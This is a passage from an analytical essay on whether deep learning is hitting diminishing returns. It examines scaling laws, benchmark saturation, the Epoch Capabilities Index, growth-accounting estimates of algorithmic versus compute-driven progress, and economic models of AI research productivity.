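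A logarithmic curve drawn on an ordinary axis seems to flatten toward the right, wherever the axis ends. If a score rises 10 points for each tenfold increase, every doubling adds about 3 points, whether from 1,000 to 2,000 units or from a million to two million. On a chart that ends at 1,000 units, the right half therefore shows a gain of only 3 points. If the axis is extended to a million units, the right half again shows a gain of only 3 points, and the part that looked like a plateau on the first chart now takes up less than a thousandth of the axis, on the far left, where the curve seems to rise steeply.

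A reader confused diminishing returns with exhaustion in a comment on Obsolete's November 2024 article *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* The reader pointed out that OpenAI's charts for o1 would show "massive plateauing" if the compute axis were linear instead of logarithmic. But the same plateau would have appeared at any earlier stage, so it doesn't show where a limit is.

A small gain per doubling is more informative, at least for customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* (2026) compares two models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. Running the tests cost $9,940 with Claude Fable 5, twice the $4,970 for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored about 3.5 points higher, a gain of 5.7 per cent.

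Many customers would reasonably decline to pay that much. But we can't tell from one doubling whether the next would add another 3.5 points or only one. Anthropic also sets the prices and can change them quickly. Thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while a later version cost $8 and $40.

### Gwern's criterion and OpenAI's Orion

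In November 2024, the economist Scott Sumner explained on Econlib why he expected language models to improve more slowly. He reasoned that a student who had absorbed ten well-chosen economics textbooks and then read a hundred more would not know ten times as much economics, and probably not even twice as much. He expected the same of models trained on more data, and quoted a Bloomberg report that three leading AI companies were seeing diminishing returns.

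Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who follows scaling research closely, replied in the comments that Sumner was right but this was not news. "The returns have always diminished, right from the start", he wrote. Researchers had measured the decline in detail and used the resulting power laws to plan their models. It would be news if a model turned out worse than those laws predicted.

Comparing a model's loss with the predicted curve is a better test for exhaustion than asking whether returns are falling. If the loss is on the curve, returns are diminishing only as fast as expected. If it stays above the curve as developers add compute, some source of improvement may be running out.

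Bloomberg reported that Orion, a large model whose first round of training OpenAI finished in September 2024, had missed the company's targets and did poorly on coding questions it had not trained on. The Information had reported that Orion improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and then a rival company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Obsolete, which collects these reports, notes that Sutskever had an interest in people believing this, because his new company had much less money than its competitors.

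Gwern thought the reports too vague to interpret. Training might have broken down partway through. The model might have learned to predict text less well than the scaling laws implied, or predicted it as well as expected without doing better on tests. It might have done better on tests without users finding it more useful. Or OpenAI might not have increased the compute much. Only a higher loss than predicted for the compute used would be evidence against the scaling laws. A model with the predicted loss but stagnant test scores would also be bad news, because lower loss would no longer bring more ability.

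Under the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues, the usual 70-fold increase in compute between GPT generations removes about half of the reducible loss, while a tenfold increase removes about a third. If Orion used only ten times as much compute as GPT-4, employees who expected an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have been disappointed even if the law had held exactly.

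OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many tests, Epoch AI gives it 137.6, compared with 126.2 for the original GPT-4 and 113.0 for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was nearly as large as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. But it took almost two years, during which methods also improved, and the 90 per cent interval for each score is several points wide. Applying Gwern's criterion properly requires the model's loss and training compute, which benchmark scores don't provide.

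The release also disappointed people because OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which had come out ten weeks earlier, scores 142.7. Developers had found a way to improve models like GPT-4 by more than pre-training a larger model would. Obsolete had anticipated this in November 2024, when it concluded that returns to scaling up pre-training, not returns to deep learning as a whole, seemed to be levelling off. It quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that in an earlier project, letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

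In Foster's terms, the industry had moved to a new curve, as chemical companies did when they replaced naphthalene. Epoch AI's scores for models without such reasoning offer little evidence that the old curve had reached its end. The best score rose by 3.8 points in the fifteen months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and by another 7.6 points in the eight months to GPT-4.5. Progress was faster in the period when the reports of a plateau appeared, although better data and methods may account for much of it.

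Epoch AI's list of record-setting models without reasoning ends with GPT-4.5. Christensen's warning applies here, because by then the leading companies were concentrating on reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The end of the list therefore doesn't show how far models without reasoning could have improved.

### Two papers that infer a wall from test scores

Two papers from December 2025 support their pessimistic conclusions with scores on MMLU, a test of exam questions, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Scores on both tests have a maximum of 100 per cent.

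*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) fits an S-shaped curve relating MMLU-Pro scores to training compute. The curve reaches 90 per cent at about 10²⁵ FLOP and levels off near 95 per cent. A tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 points at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 points at 10²⁶ and less than one point beyond 10²⁷. Shukla concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason, learn and adapt as people do.

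But he chose a curve with a built-in ceiling. He anchored it to only two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and gives no source for either model's compute. The alternatives that he says confirm the result, such as the Gompertz and Richards curves, also level off by design. He had first tried a polynomial, which has no such ceiling, but rejected it because it described current models without giving him a scaling law.

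Shukla also takes the exponent for compute, 0.34, from Hoffmann and colleagues, but in their formula 0.34 is the exponent for the number of parameters. The exponent for compute is about 0.155, well outside the range of 0.26 to 0.42 that Shukla uses for his margin of error.

Even if one accepts the curve, its final stretch, from 90 to 95 per cent accuracy, halves the number of wrong answers from ten in a hundred to five. Shukla estimates that this takes 5.6 times as much compute and calls it a poor return for five points. For comparison, halving a language model's reducible loss takes roughly 49 to 88 times as much compute.

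Shukla uses a score of 90 per cent as a stand-in for AGI, but the curve reaches that score at the amount of compute he assigns to Claude 4.1. By that standard, AGI had already arrived, which he does not claim. A more natural conclusion is that the test is too easy to measure the remaining distance to AGI.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, uses MMLU scores to argue against the idea that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi takes this as evidence of diminishing returns on research effort.

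Returns per dollar surely fell, but the shrinking gains are weak evidence of why. Suppose a model starts at 50 per cent and doubles its odds of answering correctly, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, every year. It would score 67, 80, 89, 94 and 97 per cent over the next five years, so its yearly gain would drop from 17 points to 3 even though its odds improved at a constant rate. El Louadi's figures fall by about as much over the same number of years, so they are compatible with steady progress as well as with a real slowdown.

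The paper's other main chart has a more basic flaw. It shows an "observed loss trajectory" that declines smoothly from 2012 to 2025, with no sudden acceleration. But the paper explains that El Louadi calculated this loss from the growth of training compute, using the power law from Kaplan and colleagues, rather than measuring it. The line therefore has to follow the law, and it cannot show whether real models did better or worse than the law predicted, which is the comparison Gwern's criterion requires.

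### What a capped test can show

A capped test is still informative when scores stop rising well below the maximum, as they did in the reinforcement learning runs by Khatri and colleagues. But it can no longer distinguish good models from better ones once their scores cluster near the top.

Models still had room to improve on harder tests from the same month. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) lists results that the companies reported themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 100 per cent on the AIME mathematics contest and 92 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions. But it scored only 53 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, 40 per cent on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, and about 35 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions.

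Half a year later, Claude Fable 5 scored 87 per cent on those FrontierMath tiers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026). On the hardest tier it scored 88 per cent, up from below 10 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 early in the year, a gain that MMLU scores alone would not have shown.

The same model can look barely improved on one test and much improved on another. For Claude Fable 5.2, thezvi reports a rise from 94 to 96 per cent on a multilingual version of MMLU. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, it scored 41 per cent, compared with 18 to 21 per cent for the other models in the comparison, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. These are the developer's own figures, but the contrast is much too large to come from small measurement errors.

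Looking only at the new tests would be just as misleading. Researchers design them to be hard for current models, so scores start low and have room to rise. After a year or two, scores cluster near the maximum and researchers replace the test. Someone who always follows the newest test will see rapid progress, while someone who stays with an old one will see a plateau, even if the underlying pace never changes.

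### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI is meant to get around this problem. Epoch AI places models and tests on one scale and fits an S-shaped curve to each test, which predicts a model's score from its capability. A test with a steep curve separates models over only a narrow range of capability, so it saturates sooner than one with a shallower curve. Because the tests overlap, harder ones can be used once the easier ones saturate, and the index has no maximum. Epoch AI chose the units arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

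The table shows some of the highest-scoring models at the time of their release.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 173.4 |

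The last figure comes from thezvi, who puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second at 169.8. If it holds up, the top score has risen by about 18 points a year since GPT-5, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for reasoning models since September 2024. One new model is not enough to show another acceleration, though, because the 90 per cent interval for a recent model such as Fable 5 spans more than six points.

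The index did go flat once, in the year after GPT-4's release, when the best score rose by only 0.3 points. Epoch AI notes that no later model has stayed in the lead for as long as GPT-4 did. In June 2024, Obsolete's author predicted that the next generation would bring a smaller leap, citing as one reason that models had improved only marginally since GPT-4. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, had argued that April that language models were reaching diminishing returns.

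April 2024 is also when progress accelerated, according to Epoch AI. The best score grew about 90 per cent faster in the next two years than in the previous two, roughly as reasoning models appeared and companies invested more in reinforcement learning. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured separately by the research organisation METR, began growing 40 per cent faster in October 2024. The fastest progress in the series thus followed a flat year that had looked like better evidence of a limit than any MMLU score, because the scale has no ceiling.

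These results rule out the strongest version of the exhaustion claim, that developers can no longer improve deep learning systems by increasing the inputs. They don't show how much more input the improvement required, because the index is plotted against time and the inputs have grown enormously over the same period.

The acceleration could have happened even while returns fell. Suppose that effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, grew fourfold a year before 2024 while the index rose by 7.4 points a year. Suppose that it then grew twentyfold a year while the index rose by 14 points a year. The gain from each tenfold increase in effective compute would have dropped from about 12 points to 11, even though the index was rising almost twice as fast. If effective compute had instead kept growing fourfold a year, the gain per tenfold increase would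 have nearly doubled, from about 12 points to 23.

The growth rates in this example are invented, but a jump in input growth is plausible because companies could increase their small early spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute. If that explains the acceleration, part of it will fade.

A gain of fourteen points a year is a straight line in ECI units, but nobody knows whether the step from 150 to 160 represents as much ability as the step from 130 to 140. Stretching the upper end of the scale would make progress seem to accelerate, and compressing it would make progress seem to slow, without changing the ranking of any model.

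The research effort behind the newest models is also hard to measure, because AI systems now do some of it. METR estimates that these systems speed up AI research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2's score may therefore reflect much more research effort than Anthropic's number of employees would suggest, and a chart of the index by year doesn't show that effort.

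## How much of deep learning's progress was bought with more compute

Premise 2 of the pessimistic case is that deep learning has kept up its pace because compute has grown by a large factor every year. Nobody disputes that growth. But developers also found better methods during those years, so anyone testing the premise has to separate the effect of those methods from the effect of more compute.

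### Dividing the credit with effective compute

Economists use growth accounting to divide an economy's growth among its inputs. AI researchers similarly divide progress between more compute and better methods. They combine the two in a measure called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, adopting it raises effective compute as much as tripling physical compute would.

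Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of methods, so the logarithms of their growth factors add, and each one's share of the total is its share of the growth. If physical compute grows fourfold in a year while methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold, and physical compute accounts for log(4)/log(12), or 56 per cent, of the growth.

"Methods" here includes better training data, since good data also lets a model reach a given level of performance with less compute. The calculation assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

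### A forecast from 2020

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues made one of the first broad attempts to measure how much deep learning depends on compute. They examined 1,058 papers on image recognition, translation and other tasks, and compared error rates with the compute used to achieve them. For ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, they estimated that compute rises with the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate takes about 500 times as much compute. In theory, the fourth power might be enough, in which case halving the error rate would take 16 times as much.

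They then calculated that reducing the ImageNet error rate from 11.5 to 5 per cent would take about 100,000 times as much compute and cost roughly $100 billion. They did not expect anyone to pay this, and concluded that deep learning would have to become far more efficient or stagnate.

The estimated increase in compute depends heavily on how compute is measured and which curve is fitted. The 100,000-fold figure comes from a cruder measure, hardware capacity multiplied by training time, which gave a power of about 14. With a power of nine, the same improvement would take about 1,800 times the compute. An exponential curve fitted the data roughly as well as the power law and implied a 10-trillion-fold increase.

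Thompson and colleagues also roughly estimated progress in methods. They added a time trend to the ImageNet analysis and found that three years of improvements in methods were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, or about 2.2-fold a year. They warned that finding those improvements might require more compute.

Since 2020, language models have had both better methods and far larger budgets. "The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" was right that progress relied on compute, but its warning that progress along current lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable" was premature for language models. Its specific targets concerned other tasks, so this does not refute them.

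### Estimates from past language models

Neil Thompson later worked with Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues to apply growth accounting to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 (*Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024). They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let each parameter and each token count for more every year, at a constant rate. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which means efficiency nearly tripled each year.

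Extended from 2014 to 2023, this rate makes better methods equivalent to about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for nearly 60 per cent of that growth.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the fall in prediction error each factor accounted for, averaging its contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Larger models and datasets accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement. Better methods accounted for about 41 per cent between a 2012 model and a 2016 one, but only 13 per cent between a 2018 transformer and Gopher in 2021. (The transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models.) The researchers found no clear slowdown in the improvement of methods, so they think this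 share fell because spending on compute accelerated.

These figures are very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, better methods would have the same effect as about 190 times as much compute at the slow end of that range, and about 17 million times as much at the fast end. No comparison between models in the data shows a gain close to 22,000-fold. Compute also grew as methods improved, so their effects are hard to separate, just as the effects of time and production are in experience curves.

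Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on the 2024 paper, notes that the model also wrongly treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. With updated data, the interval for the yearly gain runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

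### Why newer estimates are higher

Loss on a fixed set of texts is a narrow measure of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, in its original units, and fitted

*capability* = *k* × ln(*C*) + *b*

*C* is training compute, *k* is the gain from a given proportional increase in compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. Estimating *k* requires models of different sizes that share the same methods and data. Only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, had enough data for this estimate. Their average slope, 0.168, is the estimate of *k*.

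Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The slope for Llama 2 alone gives a factor of about 4, while the flatter slope for Llama 3.1 gives about 20. A flatter slope means extra compute improved capability less, so better methods must explain more of the improvement. Allowing for statistical error as well, the factor ranges from 1 to 50.

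The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. At constant compute, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Better methods could therefore account for anything from a fifth to nine-tenths of the progress, and more compute for the rest.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, got a higher figure by measuring how quickly the compute needed to match earlier models falls. According to Epoch AI, the median of his estimates is a 16-fold reduction a year, and his overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

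Developers who are catching up can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a shortcut called distillation that the leader did not have. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. But that 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the teacher, and we cannot learn from distillation how the first model reached its level of capability.

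Comparing individual models can also give absurd estimates of progress in methods. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that difference reflected a month's progress in methods, a year at the same rate would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 5¹², or more than 240 million.

### Training old and new methods side by side

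Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can change the methods while holding compute constant. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model design and one collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

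Newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the six years, and newer model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. When Patel and Han combined the two, the compute needed fell 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a 44-fold reduction, so estimates that multiply the benefits of individual improvements can be much too high.

The result supports Beren Millidge's view, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), that the years from 2022 to 2024 were largely a period of larger models and more data. He thinks new algorithms have begun to contribute more since then, especially in reinforcement learning, although that too depended on models first becoming good enough to solve some of the training problems.

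Careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can absorb plenty of mediocre text. Patel and Han also left out synthetic data, longer contexts and reinforcement learning, so their figure for the yearly gain is probably too low for the leading companies.

The table shows how much each estimate would leave to physical compute if compute grew fourfold a year.

| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly gain from better methods | Share of growth in effective compute due to physical compute |
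|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models trained with old and new methods | 1.57-fold | 75% |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss of published models | 3-fold | 56% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmark performance of leading models | 6-fold | 44% |
| Scher's median | Compute used to match earlier models | 16-fold | 33% |

The estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Data chosen to teach mathematics or programming can greatly raise benchmark scores without making a model much better at predicting Wikipedia articles, so estimates from benchmarks tend to be higher than those from loss. Scher's figure also includes distillation, and it is the least relevant of the four to premise 2, which is about progress at the frontier.

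Even so, physical compute accounts for at least a third of the growth in every row. The Epoch AI post includes a guess that better methods bring a 10-fold gain each year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, counting reinforcement learning and other late stages of training. At 10-fold, physical compute would account for 38 per cent of the growth.

### Do better methods lower only a constant?

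Toby Ord has argued that better methods lower the constant in a scaling law but leave the exponent unchanged. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training models of several sizes with old and new methods.

The researchers first removed improvements from a small transformer, such as newer ways of representing word order, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. All the changes together, including the switch to the transformer from an older kind of network called an LSTM, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding estimates from other studies for better data and a few further improvements raised the total to a factor of about 76, far below 22,000.

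They then trained transformers of various sizes up to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs up to about 20 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

An improvement that lowered only a constant would have cut compute by the same factor at both loss levels. The transformer's exponent was 0.093, so it needs about 27 times as much compute to lower its loss from 3.4 to 2.5. The LSTM needs about 100 times as much, which implies an exponent of about 0.067. With these exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute for a transformer and about 30,000 times as much for an LSTM. Both figures are much higher than those from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which came from different text and much larger models, so the gap between the two networks is more informative than either number.

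The switch to transformers therefore did more than lower a constant. Ord's claim fits later changes better. When Gundlach and colleagues trained a transformer without four improvements made after 2017, its exponent was almost the same as a modern transformer's.

A different kind of gain also grows with scale. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the balance between model size and data, which helped large models more than small ones because the earlier advice became worse as compute grew. This correction did not simply change the exponent.

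Gundlach and colleagues estimate that replacing LSTMs with early transformers produced a 352-fold gain at a typical compute level for 2023 (1.3 × 10²² FLOP). A better balance between model size and training data multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law.

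The 3,360-fold figure is an extrapolation over roughly five orders of magnitude of compute, and small changes in the exponents change it a great deal. Epoch AI calculated a figure of more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP from an earlier version of the results. LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning, since few researchers have studied how to scale them. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is fairly strong, but the size of that advantage at today's scale is uncertain.

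### When compute growth looks like better methods

If a method's benefit grows with scale, growth accounting can credit the method with gains that came from added compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, describes a hypothetical case in which developers switch to transformers in 2018 and never improve their methods again. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, the usual accounting still shows methods improving by about 39 per cent a year over that period.

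Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem in their own figures. A series of ever-larger transformers built with identical methods appears to gain 63 per cent a year in efficiency when measured against an LSTM, but nothing when measured against a standard transformer.

This makes premise 2 stronger than it appears from the table. Part of the gain that researchers credit to methods depended on larger training runs, and that part will stop growing if the runs do. In the 3,360-fold estimate, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of the progress in methods, measured in logarithms.

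Some improvements, by contrast, get too little credit. Patel and Han point out that much research on model design made larger training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable. Such work may save no compute in a small experiment, but a company could not spend its larger budget without it. Compute and methods were then both necessary, and no formula can divide the progress between them.

The explanation based on scale is also incomplete. Epoch AI notes that models recently improved for a year with little growth in training compute. Better data explains this improvement more easily than methods that need ever-larger runs do.

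### GPT-5 and the compute that moved elsewhere

OpenAI's GPT-5 looks like a strong case against premise 2. Released half a year after the disappointing GPT-4.5, it scored 2.65 on the scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, up from GPT-4.5's 2.09. If scores rose with training compute at the average slope of the Llama models, a gain that large would take about 28 times as much compute.

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. SemiAnalysis, a firm of industry analysts, reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 1.77. If SemiAnalysis is right, OpenAI achieved without a larger pre-training run what would otherwise have taken nearly 190 times the training compute.

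But SemiAnalysis attributes the gain to the later stages of training and to a rapid increase in compute for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had used so little compute at first that OpenAI could multiply that amount many times and still use less total training compute than it had for GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 also uses more compute when it answers. Its score of 2.65 is for a setting with long reasoning, which GPT-4.5 did not have. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but made the models much more expensive to use. Anyone who counts only training compute would attribute all of this gain to better methods.

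Compute used to train one model can also help train another. According to the Epoch AI post, there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-4.5, which was large and disappointing, contributed to its successors' progress, but their compute totals don't include the compute used to train it.

GPT-5 therefore counts against a narrow version of premise 2, in which only larger pre-training runs sustain the pace. It is consistent with the broader version, because companies could keep spending more on compute while shifting that spending from pre-training to reinforcement learning, longer answers and experiments. Bengio and colleagues found that most of AI companies' compute spending goes to research and development, which fits this explanation. The pause in larger pre-training runs may also have been temporary, since SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has solved the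 problems that caused it.

### What better methods cost

Improvements that don't come from larger training runs also cost money. Better data, for example, is expensive to make. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice problems for reinforcement learning.

Developing new algorithms takes compute for experiments as well as researchers to think of them. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Researchers can identify these only by running larger tests. Other ideas work only at large scale. Training GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been wasted effort, so a laboratory limited to models of that size might have abandoned a method that later proved extremely valuable.

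Hoffmann and colleagues had to train more than 400 models to establish their correction, although it was simple to state and anyone could copy it.

Some economic models of AI progress include both computing power and researchers as inputs. For example, *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) treats progress as the product of the two, with an elasticity of 0.20 for computing power.

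Growth accounting therefore overstates how much progress would continue if budgets were frozen. Nobody knows by how much, because companies publish little about their experiments.

Some of these gains may also run out. Most of the text collections that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages. Better selection from a fixed archive can bring only limited gains, and they did not test whether synthetic text can extend the archive.

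### The price of an old level and the price of a new one

The falling price of training a model to a given level of performance seems to contradict claims that costs are rising. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73 seven years later.

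The post gives a rough breakdown of this 600-fold fall. Cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5, and software that uses the chips more fully for 2.5. These are guesses, but they show that the price can fall a lot without a large improvement in algorithms.

The cost of using a model has fallen even faster. Lu cites a more than 280-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-3.5 on MMLU between late 2022 and late 2024. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper quoted in the forum post, found that algorithms made a given quality about three times cheaper each year among openly available models, even after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The post attributes most of this to distillation, which requires a larger model that someone has already paid to train.

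Like Altman's falling prices, these figures are for reaching levels of performance that have already been reached, whereas premise 2 depends on how much more each new level takes than the last. In image recognition, the compute needed to match an old level fell for years while the compute needed to reach a new one rose. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, trained on two processors in less than a week. By 2019, better methods had cut the compute needed to match its performance 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year.

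Over the same seven years, the compute used by the most advanced deep learning systems grew about tenfold a year, according to Thompson and colleagues. The leading image recognition system of 2019 trained for six days on about 1,000 specialised processors. A company satisfied with 2012 accuracy could spend less every year, but one that wanted the best system available had to spend far more.

Language models followed the same pattern. The cost of reproducing GPT-2's abilities fell 600-fold between 2019 and 2026, but by 2023 OpenAI had used about 5,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as it had to train GPT-2.

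## Whether AI research is getting harder, and what changes if AI does it

Developers have been finding better methods quickly for a decade, but the number of people and computers searching for them has also grown quickly. Determining whether AI research is getting harder requires comparing the gains with that effort, as Bloom and colleagues did for chips and crops. The question matters more now that AI systems do part of the research. If they can supply ever more effort, progress may continue at the same pace or even accelerate, although each unit of effort achieves less.

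### Papers, authors and benchmarks

Tamay Besiroglu applied the economists' approach to machine learning in his 2020 dissertation. He measured research output by results on 93 benchmarks and input by publications, and concluded that research productivity had been falling.

The ceiling on benchmark scores can make the fall in research productivity look steeper than it was. But studies that count publications leave out compute, so they credit researchers with some progress that came from bigger machines. Researchers' own productivity may therefore have fallen further than the figures suggest.

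The average numbers of authors and references per paper also rose across about 5,200 papers that twelve long-running AI journals and conferences published between 1983 and 2023. Economists would expect this if newcomers had to learn more before they could add anything, a problem they call the burden of knowledge. But it is weak evidence that ideas are harder to find, because neither average measures how much a paper improves AI. Academics may also cite more generously than they used to, and a researcher who helps write five papers may put no more work into each than someone who writes one alone.

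Douglas and Verstyuk include both people and computers. Their production function is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.2 × *L*^0.8

*Y* is the output of AI research, *K* is the stock of computing power in the United States, *L* is the number of people who work as computer scientists or systems analysts, and *A* is a constant. The exponents were not fitted to data on AI. In American research organisations, pay makes up about 80 per cent of the value added, and in a competitive market an input's share of income should equal its elasticity.

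Computing power doubled roughly every two years, so computing power raised to the power 0.2 doubled roughly every ten. The yearly numbers of AI papers and patents grew at about that rate. The equation accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in papers and 93 per cent in patents.

The equation fits the performance of AI systems less well. Douglas and Verstyuk combined 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets into an index that rises when researchers beat a record or introduce a new test. The index doubles every two and a half to three years, much faster than the number of papers, and the equation accounts for 73 per cent of its variation over 14 yearly observations. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI's share of total computing power has risen, whereas the equation assumes that it stayed constant. The revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose from the equivalent of 1 per cent of American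 investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18 per cent in 2022.

These fits are weaker evidence than they look, because series that rise steadily tend to fit one another. The exponents may also be wrong for today's AI companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up only about a third of the cost of training leading models. By Douglas and Verstyuk's reasoning, the labour exponent at those companies would then be about a third instead of 0.8, and compute would account for most of the rest.

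The equation also has no term for ideas becoming harder to find. With *A* constant, doubling both the people and the computers always doubles the output. Douglas and Verstyuk leave open whether *A* has changed, so we can't tell from their results whether AI research has become harder.

### Estimating the returns to research effort

In the idea production function, the exponent β measures how much harder research gets as technology advances. The returns to research effort are *r* = λ/β, where λ is the exponent on research effort. If *r* is 2 and growth is steady, each doubling of research effort brings two doublings of the technology level.

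Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compare four ways to estimate *r*:

- Divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the input, which they call the naive method.
- Fit an approximate version of the equation by linear regression.
- Add random shocks to the equation and find the λ and β that make the observed history most probable (maximum likelihood).
- Start from a wide range of plausible values and narrow it with whatever data exist (Bayesian inference).

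Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program, between 2013 and 2024. They measured output by how much less computation the program needed to play at a given strength, and counted a gain of about 99 points on the Elo scale, the usual chess rating, as one doubling of efficiency. They measured input by the number of tests run per day on the platform where developers try out changes.

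Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and tests by 23 per cent, so the naive method gives an *r* of 2.4. Maximum likelihood gives 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimates differ so much because the naive method assumes steady growth in both series, which chess had not reached. For example, efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. If *r* is 0.825 and tests keep growing by 23 per cent a year, efficiency growth would eventually slow to about 19 per cent a year.

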